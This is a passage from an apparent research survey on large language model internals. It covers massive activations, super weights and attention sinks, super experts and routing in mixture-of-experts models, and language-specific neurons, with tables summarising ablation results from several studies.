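| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
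| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

One model, OLMo-2-7B, showed no massive activations. In models that have them, the size of these activations does not determine whether the model collapses when they are removed. The values in Gemma 3 exceed about 65,500, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, yet Gemma-3-12B performs almost as well without them.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict the damage from zeroing these values. They report only a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm in models where the values jump up within a few early layers than in models where they grow in steps. This may partly be an effect of the method. The experiment zeroes the values once, in the layer where they first appear. If later layers add to the same channels, they may rebuild the massive activation, and the model would seem not to need it.

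The results help explain why Subramanian and colleagues failed to break five models by zeroing their largest weights. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the massive activations does little harm, so zeroing a weight that only contributes to them is unlikely to break the model. The small Llama 3.2 models do depend on massive activations, so this explanation does not apply to them.

The critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found are probably the points at which massive activations enter the residual stream, since most of them are outputs of down-projections. Gemma-7B is the extreme case in both experiments, with a perplexity above 10²¹ in each. Still, confirming that the neurons and the massive activations are the same would require comparing their coordinates in each model.

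### How an MLP block produces the value

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early MLP blocks. Their explanation starts from how a neuron gets its value. If the gate's entry for a neuron is large and positive, the function σ leaves it almost unchanged, and

value of neuron i ≈ (gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

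where x is the block's input, and gᵢ and uᵢ are the matching rows of the gate and the up-projection. In the neurons responsible for massive activations, the two rows point in nearly the same direction, so the product is close to a square. When the down-projection adds up the neurons' contributions to a channel with massive activations, one direction s dominates the whole sum:

amount added to channel k ≈ λₖ · (s · x)²

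The gain λₖ is very large for these channels, partly because the down-projection has unusually large weights there. A super weight is one of those weights.

Normalisation gives every input the same length, so the output depends only on the input's angle to the trigger direction s, and it grows with the square of their cosine similarity. A token with a similarity of 0.9 gets an output 81 times as large as one with a similarity of 0.1. All the affected channels in a model share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

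Almost any token matches the trigger direction when it comes first in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards s. Sun and colleagues tested every token of the vocabulary in first position in seven models. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations, and across the seven models the share ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from low-resource scripts, whose input vectors had hardly changed from their random starting values during training.

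Full stops and line breaks that appear later in a text can produce massive activations. According to Sun and colleagues, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they are in nearly the same situation as a first token, which can attend only to itself. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) also finds that a layer's weights predict which direction triggers the jump in activation size, but reports that the computation leading to the jump differs between first and later tokens.

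This derivation assumes that σ leaves the gate's results almost unchanged, which does not hold in general. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the gate's output before and after σ in six models. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama-2-7B but 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they judge the assumption acceptable only for Llama-2-7B.

One proposed trigger is a single channel of the block's *input*, which is channel 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In one experiment, the model received sequences of five random tokens, which could come from any language. The first token of one sequence, the Czech word "stejně", had a value of 8.8 in channel 894, while the other four tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0. Only the Czech word produced massive activations.

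If the value x in this channel is large enough, it dominates both the gate and the up-projection, so each neuron's gate and up-projection results are both roughly proportional to x. σ suppresses the neurons whose gate result is negative. For the rest, the product of the two results grows with x². This is the same quadratic growth as before, but it does not require σ to leave every entry unchanged.

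In Llama-3.2-1B, the result depends almost entirely on neuron 1,417, which accounts for 99.98% of the total when Mao and colleagues square each neuron's contribution and add the squares. In Llama-2-7B, two neurons dominate, including neuron 7,890, which the super weight connects to channel 2,533.

A single neuron that feeds several channels could also explain why the small Llama 3.2 models keep working after losing any one critical neuron but not after losing all four. Each removal would suppress one channel and leave the others large. If so, zeroing neuron 1,417 should do as much damage as removing all the massive activations together.

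Mao and colleagues support their claim with artificial inputs. When they gave the block random vectors, moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or channel 1,742 did not. Their test on real sentences gives weaker support. They overwrote channel 894 for the first token and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 before the change and stayed near that for every value down to −2.5, a range that includes all the values the channel had on the four ordinary tokens. It fell to 0.46 when they set the channel to −7.5 or lower. So a large value in channel 894 is enough to produce massive activations, but taking that value away does not remove their usual effect. Other channels probably help to trigger them.

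Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the normalisation before the MLP block also contributes. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the normalisation's largest learned weights fall on channels where the first token is already strong, and the MLP block then amplifies the result. Shi and colleagues find a single such layer in every model they examine. However, Sun and colleagues (2026) list two in Qwen2.5-7B, and in some older models the values build up over many layers.

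Once a massive activation enters the residual stream, it stays there until near the end of the model, because what later blocks add to its channel is typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. One or a few blocks near the end then cancel it by adding a value of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, this happens in the second-to-last layer.

### From a large value to an attention sink

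The size of a massive activation has its main effect through normalisation, where the shared divisor is the root mean square of all the channels. Take a token with 4,096 channels, of which one has the value 2,000 and the rest have values of 1 or −1. Its root mean square is

√( (2,000² + 4,095) / 4,096 ) ≈ 31.3

After the division, the ordinary channels have a size of about 0.03 and the large one is 64. No channel can exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, so raising the massive activation from 2,000 to 4,000 would hardly change its normalized value.

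After normalisation, two such tokens give the next block almost the same input, even if their other channels are completely different. If every ordinary channel is 1 in one token and −1 in the other, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is still 0.998.

The first token's key in an attention head is nearly constant, because the head computes it almost entirely from one or a few channels. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie close to this key, so the first token gets a high score whatever the text is about. Suppose it scores 6 and a hundred other tokens score 0. The head exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the first token receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 100), or about 80% of the attention.

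A token that attracts attention in this way is called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no other token is relevant, most of the weight goes to the sink. The head then adds nearly the same vector to every token, much like a built-in constant. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that, from the third layer of Llama-2-7B on, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, immediately after those activations appear.

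This helps explain why halving the critical neurons' values harmed Llama-3.3-70B much less than zeroing them did. In the example above, halving the massive activation to 1,000 would leave the large channel at about 64 after normalisation. Zeroing it would make every other channel grow roughly 31-fold, and the first token would no longer be nearly constant.

The same account explains less well why reversing the sign of the values did far less damage than zeroing them in Qin and colleagues' experiment. Under this account, the reversal should make the first token's key point the opposite way, so that a high score becomes a low one. Perhaps the model depends partly on the first token's other channels staying small, which they would with either sign.

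*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) directly tests the link between massive activations and sinks. Clamping three channels with massive activations in Llama-3-8B removed the sink. Applying an attention pattern repeatedly can temporarily amplify a disturbance, and Li's measure of how strongly this can happen rose from 1.4 to 7.4 after the clamping. Sinks may therefore keep information from mixing too strongly as it passes through the layers. GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, which use an older form of normalisation, have sinks that do not rely on such channels.

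Strong sinks aren't necessarily ideal. Shi and colleagues suppressed some of the channels that dominate the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B, which weakened the model's sinks without removing them. The model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model can tolerate somewhat weaker sinks.

### Models without massive activations

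Sun and colleagues (2026) separated massive activations from sinks, which makes it easier to tell which of the two a model needs. They trained models of about 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design each time. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of heads that put a large part of their attention on a sink.

| Change to the design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
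|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A function that limits each channel separately, in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions, not 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

An extra normalisation step prevents a block from adding an enormous value to the residual stream. A model with this step still developed attention sinks, and its predictions were slightly better. Another design limits each channel separately, so a large channel cannot shrink the others, and a massive activation would not turn a token into a near-constant vector. The model with this design marked the first token in another way and had an even higher sink ratio.

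Sinks were harder to remove by changing the size of the attention heads, because the smallest heads also made the model worse. Sun and colleagues eliminated both sinks and massive activations, with little increase in perplexity, by adding a gate to attention. The gate can reduce a head's output separately for each token, so a head with nothing to contribute no longer needs a sink.

A language model can therefore predict text well without either phenomenon. A trained Llama model fails without its massive activations because training adjusted the other weights to depend on them. This dependence comes from the model's design and training, so future models may not have it.

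LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing strictly from left to right, also depends heavily on a single channel. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that channel 3,848 has a very large value on every token, and that removing it made the model repeat the same tokens regardless of the prompt. Removing the channel with the largest values in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a small set of school mathematics problems by only about four points. LLaDA has no first token that all the others must attend to, which may be why its large value appears throughout the text.

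### How the values form during training

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed these values through training in their own small models and in Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. They found that which channel becomes large depends on chance. In one of their models, with 51 million weights, channel 207 became large, but when they trained the same model from a different random start, channel 263 did. Three versions of Pythia-410m had no channel in common among their top three.

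The channels that will dominate are settled early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that end up largest hold the top three places from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Over the rest of training, channels just below the top shrink, and a clear gap opens between the leading few and the others.

Because the choice of channel is so arbitrary, two separately trained models should rarely use the same one. Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B, both from the company Mistral, appear to share one. Sun and colleagues (2024) found Mixtral's massive activations in channels 2,070 and 3,398, and Apple lists a super weight in Mistral-7B that writes into channel 2,070. The chance of such a match between unrelated models of this width is about one in 2,000. The most likely reason is that Mistral started Mixtral's training from Mistral-7B's weights.

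Barez and colleagues point out that the architecture gives no channel a special role. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so gives individual channels a special role. They also cite a model with 1.4 billion weights whose developers chose a different algorithm and avoided the outliers.

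Large values may help during training by protecting the first token from a build-up of training signals. Almost every later token attends to the first, so their training signals add up there. The normalisation step divides this combined signal by the token's overall size, so a larger token receives a weaker signal. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large channels one at a time from their small model. The strength of the signal multiplied by the token's size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. The protection depends on the token's total size, and the largest channel contributes only part of that. But their small model has many fairly large channels, so this may be less true of Llama 2, where one or two channels dominate.

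Weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, limits the growth. When McClendon and colleagues switched it off near the peak, the typical size of the token's values kept rising. With decay on, it fell by 11% over the same period, even though the learning rate stayed the same. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so decay four times as strong halved the peak. Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in much larger models, where removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse.

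Li measured the damping effect of sinks over the training of Pythia-410m and found that it reached half its final strength after 8.4 billion tokens. In Pythia, that is step 4,000, when the largest channels settle. The damping effect and these channels may well develop together, but the timing alone does not show that one causes the other, especially since Li found that this model's sinks do not work through its massive activations.

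### Why the damage does not depend on the language

When the input starts with a BOS token, the model's first massive activations occur at that token and do not depend on the text after it, so they are the same for a Greek poem and an English manual. Without a BOS token, almost any first word produces them, as the Czech example illustrates. Every later token can attend to this first position, and many attention heads rely on it. Removing the massive activations therefore disturbs those heads in any language.

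This explains why Zhang and colleagues ruined Llama-2-13B's performance on Chinese text by disturbing channels that other researchers had found with English text. It also supports the view that their damaged model mainly relearned a constant from a little Chinese text.

Most of the evidence for a universal constant still comes from English text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest values in every passage, but all of them came from English Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues (2024) and Owen and colleagues also measured perplexity on English collections. A simple test would be to insert the average values from English text while the model processes twenty other languages, and check whether perplexity stays the same in each.

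The first token would probably pass that test, but later positions are less certain. Llama-2-7B has its second pair of massive activations on the first full stop or line break. Thai does not normally end sentences with full stops, and Chinese uses a different character, so these languages may have their later sinks elsewhere, or have fewer of them. Rare scripts could be another exception when there is no BOS token, since some of their characters fail to produce massive activations in first position.

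The mechanism does not explain some of the earlier results. Losing a constant should hurt every language, but this doesn't predict that damage to Llama 2's core region would leave perplexity about 18 times as high in Greek as in English. That difference may mean little, since the model had failed in both languages. Zhang and colleagues also destroyed Llama-2-13B with large removals of weights that spared both outlier channels, presumably because the model needs many of its other weights too.

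The single normalisation weight that Zhang and colleagues changed is harder to explain. It belongs to channel 2,100, one of the two with massive activations, but it is in layer 1, before those activations appear, so it cannot be suppressing them there. Changing it may alter the input to the MLP block that produces the massive activations, though this is only a guess.

The largest gap concerns the super weight. In Llama-7B, restoring the massive activation after removing the super weight recovered only about 42% of the lost quality. In the averaging test on Llama 2, a fixed value in the right place worked as well as the original, but that test left all the weights intact. Much of the super weight's importance must therefore come from something the restoration did not replace, such as the smaller amounts the weight adds to other tokens, or massive activations on full stops and line breaks.

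The massive activation in Llama-2-7B also depends on weights other than the super weight. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the down-projection containing the super weight with simpler, increasingly accurate approximations. The massive activation did not return unless the approximation reproduced the super weight, but reproducing that weight was not enough. A compression method that also kept other important weights recovered 95% of the activation's size. This fits the finding that two neurons dominate the output of that block.

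## Do mixture-of-experts models have experts that serve every language?

In dense Llama and Qwen models, one or two early MLP blocks produce the massive activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, a single expert could produce them for every text, whatever its language. An expert could also serve every language by processing words from all of them.

Four recent studies looked for experts that serve every language. All four include Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts, eight of which process each token.

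### Three experts out of 6,144

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched for the experts behind massive activations. For each expert, they recorded the largest value that its down-projection produced on sample text. They call it a super expert if it meets three conditions:

- its value is above the 99.5th percentile for all experts in the model
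- its value is more than a tenth of the largest one
- it is in a layer where massive activations form

The last condition matters because some experts in the final layers also produce extreme values, but removing three of them from Qwen3 raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

| Model | Experts | Super experts | Largest values, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 744, 540, 430, 63.5 |
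| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 616, 536, 171, 143 (tenth: 67) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 1,424, 462, 112.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 1 | 5,600, 302 |

In three of the models, a wide gap separates the super experts from the rest, so the exact cut-off hardly matters. DeepSeek-R1 is less clear-cut, because its tenth-largest value, 67, is close to the cut-off of 61.6.

Su and colleagues then made each model skip its super experts whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts instead. The table shows the results for two models that reason at length before answering. MATH-500 and AIME contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

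| | Qwen3, intact | Super experts skipped | Random experts skipped | DeepSeek-R1, intact | Super experts skipped | Random experts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 1.4% | 89.0% | 97.6% | 4.0% | 98.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 0% | 77.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.6% | 18.7% | 61.6% | 71.5% | 5.1% | 72.6% |
| Perplexity (WikiText-2) | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |

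DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly all its ability to solve problems, but its perplexity rose only to 5.18, a tiny increase compared with Llama-7B's after it lost its super weight. This is probably because a perplexity test gives the model the correct preceding words at every step. When the model reasons, it builds on thousands of its own tokens, and small errors can accumulate until it gets stuck in a loop. In one example, the damaged DeepSeek-R1 ended up repeating "the". The damaged Qwen3 still wrote fluent sentences, but it could no longer state the formula in the question and kept repeating the same paragraph.

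The damage was milder on tests that need less reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3's average on nine standard tests fell from 70.2% to 55.0%. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 89.6% to 42.4%.

The comparison with random experts is less fair for DeepSeek-R1 than for Qwen3. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token by design, while Qwen3 has no shared experts. A random draw of ten experts from DeepSeek-R1 would almost always contain only routed experts, which each process a small fraction of the tokens. A better control would remove five other shared experts.

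### One token in every text

Super experts affect the whole text through its first token. In Qwen3, the router gives them exceptionally high scores for that token but spreads its scores much more evenly for other tokens. The three super experts sit in successive layers (expert 68 in the first of these layers, then 92, then 82) and build up the massive activation in steps. Su and colleagues traced each expert's contribution to a single weight, and all three weights write into channel 940 of the residual stream.

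Skipping all three experts eliminated the massive activations. The first token also lost about 90% or more of the attention it had received in later layers. As in models without experts, the massive activations led to an attention sink at the first token.

Super experts were in the same places for English web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics, code, and legal and medical text. They were also the same in the base version of Qwen3 and in three versions with further training. However, the comparison covers only two human languages and shows only where the experts are. All the tests of what happens without them were in English. They are probably just as necessary in Chinese, since the text still has a first token and later tokens still rely on it. Rare scripts may be an exception, as in Llama models.

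The same study supports the earlier guess that a single neuron, number 1,417, feeds several of the channels that Llama-3.2-1B, a model without experts, depends on. When Su and colleagues removed four weights connecting this neuron to four different channels, the model answered a simple equation with strings of meaningless fragments. The result fits the guess, but they show only one prompt for this model.

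They also suggest that super experts help a model recognise where a text should end. In a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3.2-1B, the features most closely tied to neuron 1,417 were active on the marker that ends a text. This is weak evidence about super experts because Llama-3.2-1B has none, and damaged models often repeat themselves for other reasons.

### A standing committee, mostly for English exams

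In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that the router uses heavily regardless of subject. They sorted the exam questions in MMLU, which are in English and cover 57 subjects, into nine areas such as physics, law and the humanities. For each area, they then ranked the experts in each layer by the average weight the router gave them.

They compared two areas using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both top lists divided by the number in at least one. If two lists of eight experts share seven, they contain nine different experts in total, so the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. Two random lists of eight from 128 experts would usually share one expert or none, for a similarity of at most 0.07.

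The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the router distributes its weight. For E experts with average weights c₁ to c_E,

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / ( 2 · E · Σᵢ cᵢ )

If four experts each carry a quarter of the weight, the Gini is 0. If one carries 0.7 and the others carry 0.1 each, the differences add up to 3.6, and dividing by 8 gives a Gini of 0.45.

| Model | Experts per layer (used per token) | Mean Jaccard | Gini | Gini if the same few experts always shared the weight equally |
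|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 (8) | 0.87 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 0.87 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 0.87 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The last column gives a baseline, 1 − k/E, where k is the number of routed experts used per token. The Gini values are barely above it, so they add little to the Jaccard result. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger pools of experts make a small group more dominant, but Qwen3 would rank highest on the baseline alone.

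This baseline applies only if they gave unselected experts zero weight. They state that they used the router's full distribution, in which every expert has some weight. But the share of experts in use falls as low as 12%, 9% and 6% in the three models, almost exactly the share the router selects for a single token, so they probably counted only the selected experts.

The format of the exam may also partly explain the high overlap between subjects. Wang and colleagues read the router's weights at the last token of each question. If the questions all end with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, the router would likely pick similar experts. In their examples, the router sends common words such as "the" and "which" to the same experts in several subject areas.

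Each layer's "standing committee" is chosen from the frequently used experts. A member must be among the top experts in more than 80% of the areas, and no other candidate may have both a better average rank and a steadier one. The committees have one to five members per layer and receive up to 70.5% of the routing weight. Membership can change with the number of experts used per token. When OLMoE used six instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained on its committees.

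The nine subject areas were all in English, so they can't show whether an expert serves every language. Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using 1,000 web passages in ten languages, which they sorted into European, Asian, Middle Eastern and other groups. A committee included only experts that ranked highly in all four groups. The committees had one to four members and received between 12% and 66% of the routing weight, so this model has experts it uses heavily across very different languages.

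Switching from English exams to multilingual text, which changed both language and format, replaced most of the dominant experts. Wang and colleagues list multilingual committees for 14 layers. In eight layers, the multilingual and exam committees share one member, and in the other six they share none. Chance would produce only about one shared member across all 14 layers, so some experts do seem to dominate both kinds of text.

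Wang and colleagues also tested whether the committee is necessary by blocking it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of exam questions answered correctly fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2, 9% for layer 10 and 3% for layer 26. These results are hard to accept as they stand. The committee in layer 10 is a single expert, yet blocking it did more harm than skipping both of the model's super experts, which lowered its MMLU score from 55.0% to 41.8% in Su and colleagues' tests. With layer 26 blocked, the model answered 3% of questions correctly and 59% incorrectly, so about one in twenty of its answers was correct, compared with the one in four expected from guessing among four options. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the model formatted its answers or how the researchers scored them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the committee with random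 experts or with equally busy ones.

### Languages meet in the middle layers

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared languages directly. They ran translations of the same sentences through four models and averaged the router's weights over each sentence. They then measured how far these averages, P, differed from those for the English version, Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

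JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second distribution predicts the first. The result is 0 if both sentences use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if they have no expert in common. If one sentence splits its weight 75 to 25 between two experts and the other splits it 25 to 75, the result is 0.19. Bandarkar and colleagues also adjusted for the router's tendency to concentrate its weight on fewer experts in later layers.

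Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the early and late layers and least in the middle. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which its developers trained for English only, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. In Phi-3.5-MoE, it appeared only from the third layer on. That model's first layer sent every language to the same few experts, and Bandarkar and colleagues found no explanation for this.

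In their middle layers, the models routed languages they handled well more like English. In OLMoE, the correlation between how far a language's routing diverged from English and the model's reading comprehension in that language was between −0.80 and −0.95. The correlation was weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at −0.40 to −0.60. For Bambara, which the models handled very poorly, routing stayed far from English throughout. The correlation doesn't establish that similar routing causes better performance, because a language with more training data would probably have both.

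Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same pattern in Qwen3 and went on to remove experts. They looked at the experts that the router used most often for each of ten languages. For each one, they calculated what share of its use came from each language:

share for language L = frequency of use in L / sum of the frequencies in all ten languages

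An expert is language-exclusive if one language's share exceeds a threshold, and language-shared otherwise. Suppose the router picks an expert for 30% of Swahili tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the other nine languages. Swahili's share is then 30/(30 + 9 × 2), or about 63%.

English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, followed by Swahili and Bengali. German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic had few. Chen and colleagues infer that the model does well in these six languages by using experts from English and Chinese, whereas Swahili and Bengali are poorly connected to the shared experts. The choice of languages may explain part of the difference. An expert for Romance languages would count as shared because both French and Spanish would use it, but an expert for Swahili and its relatives would count as exclusive because the sample includes no close relative of Swahili.

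They then blocked each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers. The table gives accuracy on the MGSM mathematics problems and the share of answers that Qwen3 wrote in the right language.

| Language | Accuracy, intact | Early experts blocked | Middle experts blocked | Late experts blocked | Right language, intact | Right language, late experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
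| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% | 97.6% | 24.8% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 12.4% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 3.6% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Without its early experts for Swahili, the model misread the questions, but its accuracy in the other seven languages tested fell by only 1.6 points on average. Without its late experts for French, it solved the math problems as well as before but hardly ever answered in French, so those experts have a form of control over the language of the answer.

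Blocking the exclusive experts in the middle layers has a small effect. These layers have few exclusive experts, so blocking them removes very little, and the shared experts stay in place throughout. The experiment therefore does not quite show that shared experts do the main processing there, although Chen and colleagues take it as causal evidence that they do.

### Pushing the router towards English

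If languages perform worse because they miss useful shared experts, pushing the router towards those experts should help. Bandarkar and colleagues first identified experts that the router picks much more often for English mathematics than for general text. They then raised the scores of these experts in the middle layers while the model solved problems in other languages. In the gentler version,

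new score = old score + λ · s

where s is the standard deviation of the router's scores for that token and λ is usually 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, each chosen expert gains 1 point. In the stronger version, a chosen expert gets the top score for every token. They repeated the test with medical questions and experts chosen from English medical text.

| Model | Experts boosted for maths | MGSM, average outside English | With boost | Medical questions, average outside English | With boost |
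|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

The averages rose in all six cases. English scores on MGSM fell slightly in all three models, so the boost does not simply make a model better at mathematics. Boosting experts just outside the chosen middle layers made performance worse.

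Results for single languages are much less reliable. Swahili scores rose by 9.6 points in GPT-OSS-20B, but Thai scores fell by 4.4 in Qwen3. In Bandarkar and colleagues' opening example, the Bengali score on MGSM rises from 77.6% to 82.4%, but in their detailed results for Qwen3 it rises from 77.6% to only 79.6%. With 250 questions per language, the gain is either twelve questions or five. They also tuned the selection of experts and the strength of the boost for each model, which would exaggerate the gains if they tuned on the test questions.

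Chen and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen3. The boost towards each shared expert depended on how strongly that expert was associated with English or Chinese. On another set of mathematics problems, the average score over six languages rose by 1.9 points when the boost was based on English and by 0.7 points when it was based on Chinese. Most of the gain with the English-based boost came from Swahili, which rose by 7.2 points, while the other five languages rose by 0.8 points on average.

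They also report that a related guide language works better, based partly on the finding that Japanese improved with Chinese and not with English. But all the scores move in steps of 0.8 points, which would correspond to 125 questions per language. Japanese improved by 0.8 points, so the claim about Japanese may rest on a single question.

### Busy experts and necessary experts

Qwen3's three super experts do not appear on its standing committees, however the layers are numbered. (DeepSeek-V2-Lite is less clear. Su and colleagues list expert 38 in layer 4 as a super expert, and Wang and colleagues list expert 38 in layer 5 as that layer's only committee member, so they may be describing the same expert with different numbering.) The Qwen3 results are compatible because a super expert does its crucial work on the first token, while Wang and colleagues measure routing at the last token. An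 expert that handles only the first token of a 500-token text accounts for a tiny share of expert use, even if the model can't solve a mathematics problem without it. A developer who compressed Qwen3 by deleting its least-used experts could therefore easily delete a super expert.

The committees in Qwen3 may include experts that serve only English. All nine subject areas in that test were in English, so an English-exclusive expert could qualify in every one. Chen and colleagues found that English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts in the same model, mainly in early and late layers. Comparing the committee members with the list of English-exclusive experts would show how many appear in both.

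The studies seem to disagree more directly about subjects. Wang and colleagues call specialisation largely an illusion, but Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that the router selects much more often for mathematics or medicine. They also found that these subjects differ most from general text in the middle layers, where languages differ least. Both studies could be right, because the 22 mathematics experts in Qwen3 are spread over 28 layers, an average of fewer than one per layer. Two subjects that shared seven of their eight experts would still have a Jaccard similarity of 0.78.

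Bandarkar and colleagues found no experts that specialized both in mathematics or medicine and in languages other than English. They interpret this as evidence that knowing a language is separate from knowing a subject. But few experts meet their strict threshold for either kind of specialist, so there might be little overlap by chance alone. Their experiments with switching experts off are more persuasive. They could suppress many language specialists in the middle layers, or subject specialists in the early and late layers, without much harm. Suppressing language specialists in the early and late layers, or subject specialists in the middle layers, caused a large drop in performance.

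That experiment suggests that the model needs some of its middle-layer experts for particular subjects, but not that it needs the language-shared experts in every language. To test this, researchers could block shared experts in the middle layers and compare the damage in each language with the damage from blocking unshared experts that are used equally often. Safety training aimed at shared experts would also depend on the answer.

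It is also unclear how much we can learn about a text from the experts the router chooses. The router sends the first token of nearly every text to the super experts, so their use reveals almost nothing. We can identify the language when the router uses an exclusive expert. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the router may respond more to meaning than to vocabulary in the middle layers. A probe trained on routing in English and tested on Thai could test this.

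## Do ordinary neurons, heads and features divide the work by language?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can send French and Swahili tokens to different experts. A model without experts passes every token through the same blocks, so it can divide the work by language only if different neurons, heads or features respond to different languages. Researchers have looked for this division in all three.

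### A score for language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages through Llama 2 and several other models, with 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language on which it was active, meaning that its gate entry was above zero. They divided these shares by their sum, so that they add up to one, and calculated

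entropy = −Σ qₖ · ln qₖ

where qₖ is the rescaled share for language k. Here are two invented neurons and three languages:

| | Active on English tokens | French tokens | Chinese tokens | Rescaled shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 8% | 64% | 8% | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Neuron B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 1.09 |

With three languages, the entropy can range from 0, for a neuron active in only one, to ln 3 (about 1.10), for a neuron equally active in all three. Neuron A is therefore fairly specific to French, and neuron B is shared. A neuron active on 0.8%, 6.4% and 0.8% of tokens would have the same entropy as neuron A, even though it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and keep only those whose activity exceeds a threshold in at least one language. In the largest Llama 2 model, the threshold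 is 51.5% of tokens.

That model has 2.29 million neurons, of which about 23,000 qualified as language-specific. English had 836, and each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. These counts add up to about 34,500, so each language-specific neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average.

Tang and colleagues then set one language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

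| Neurons zeroed | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
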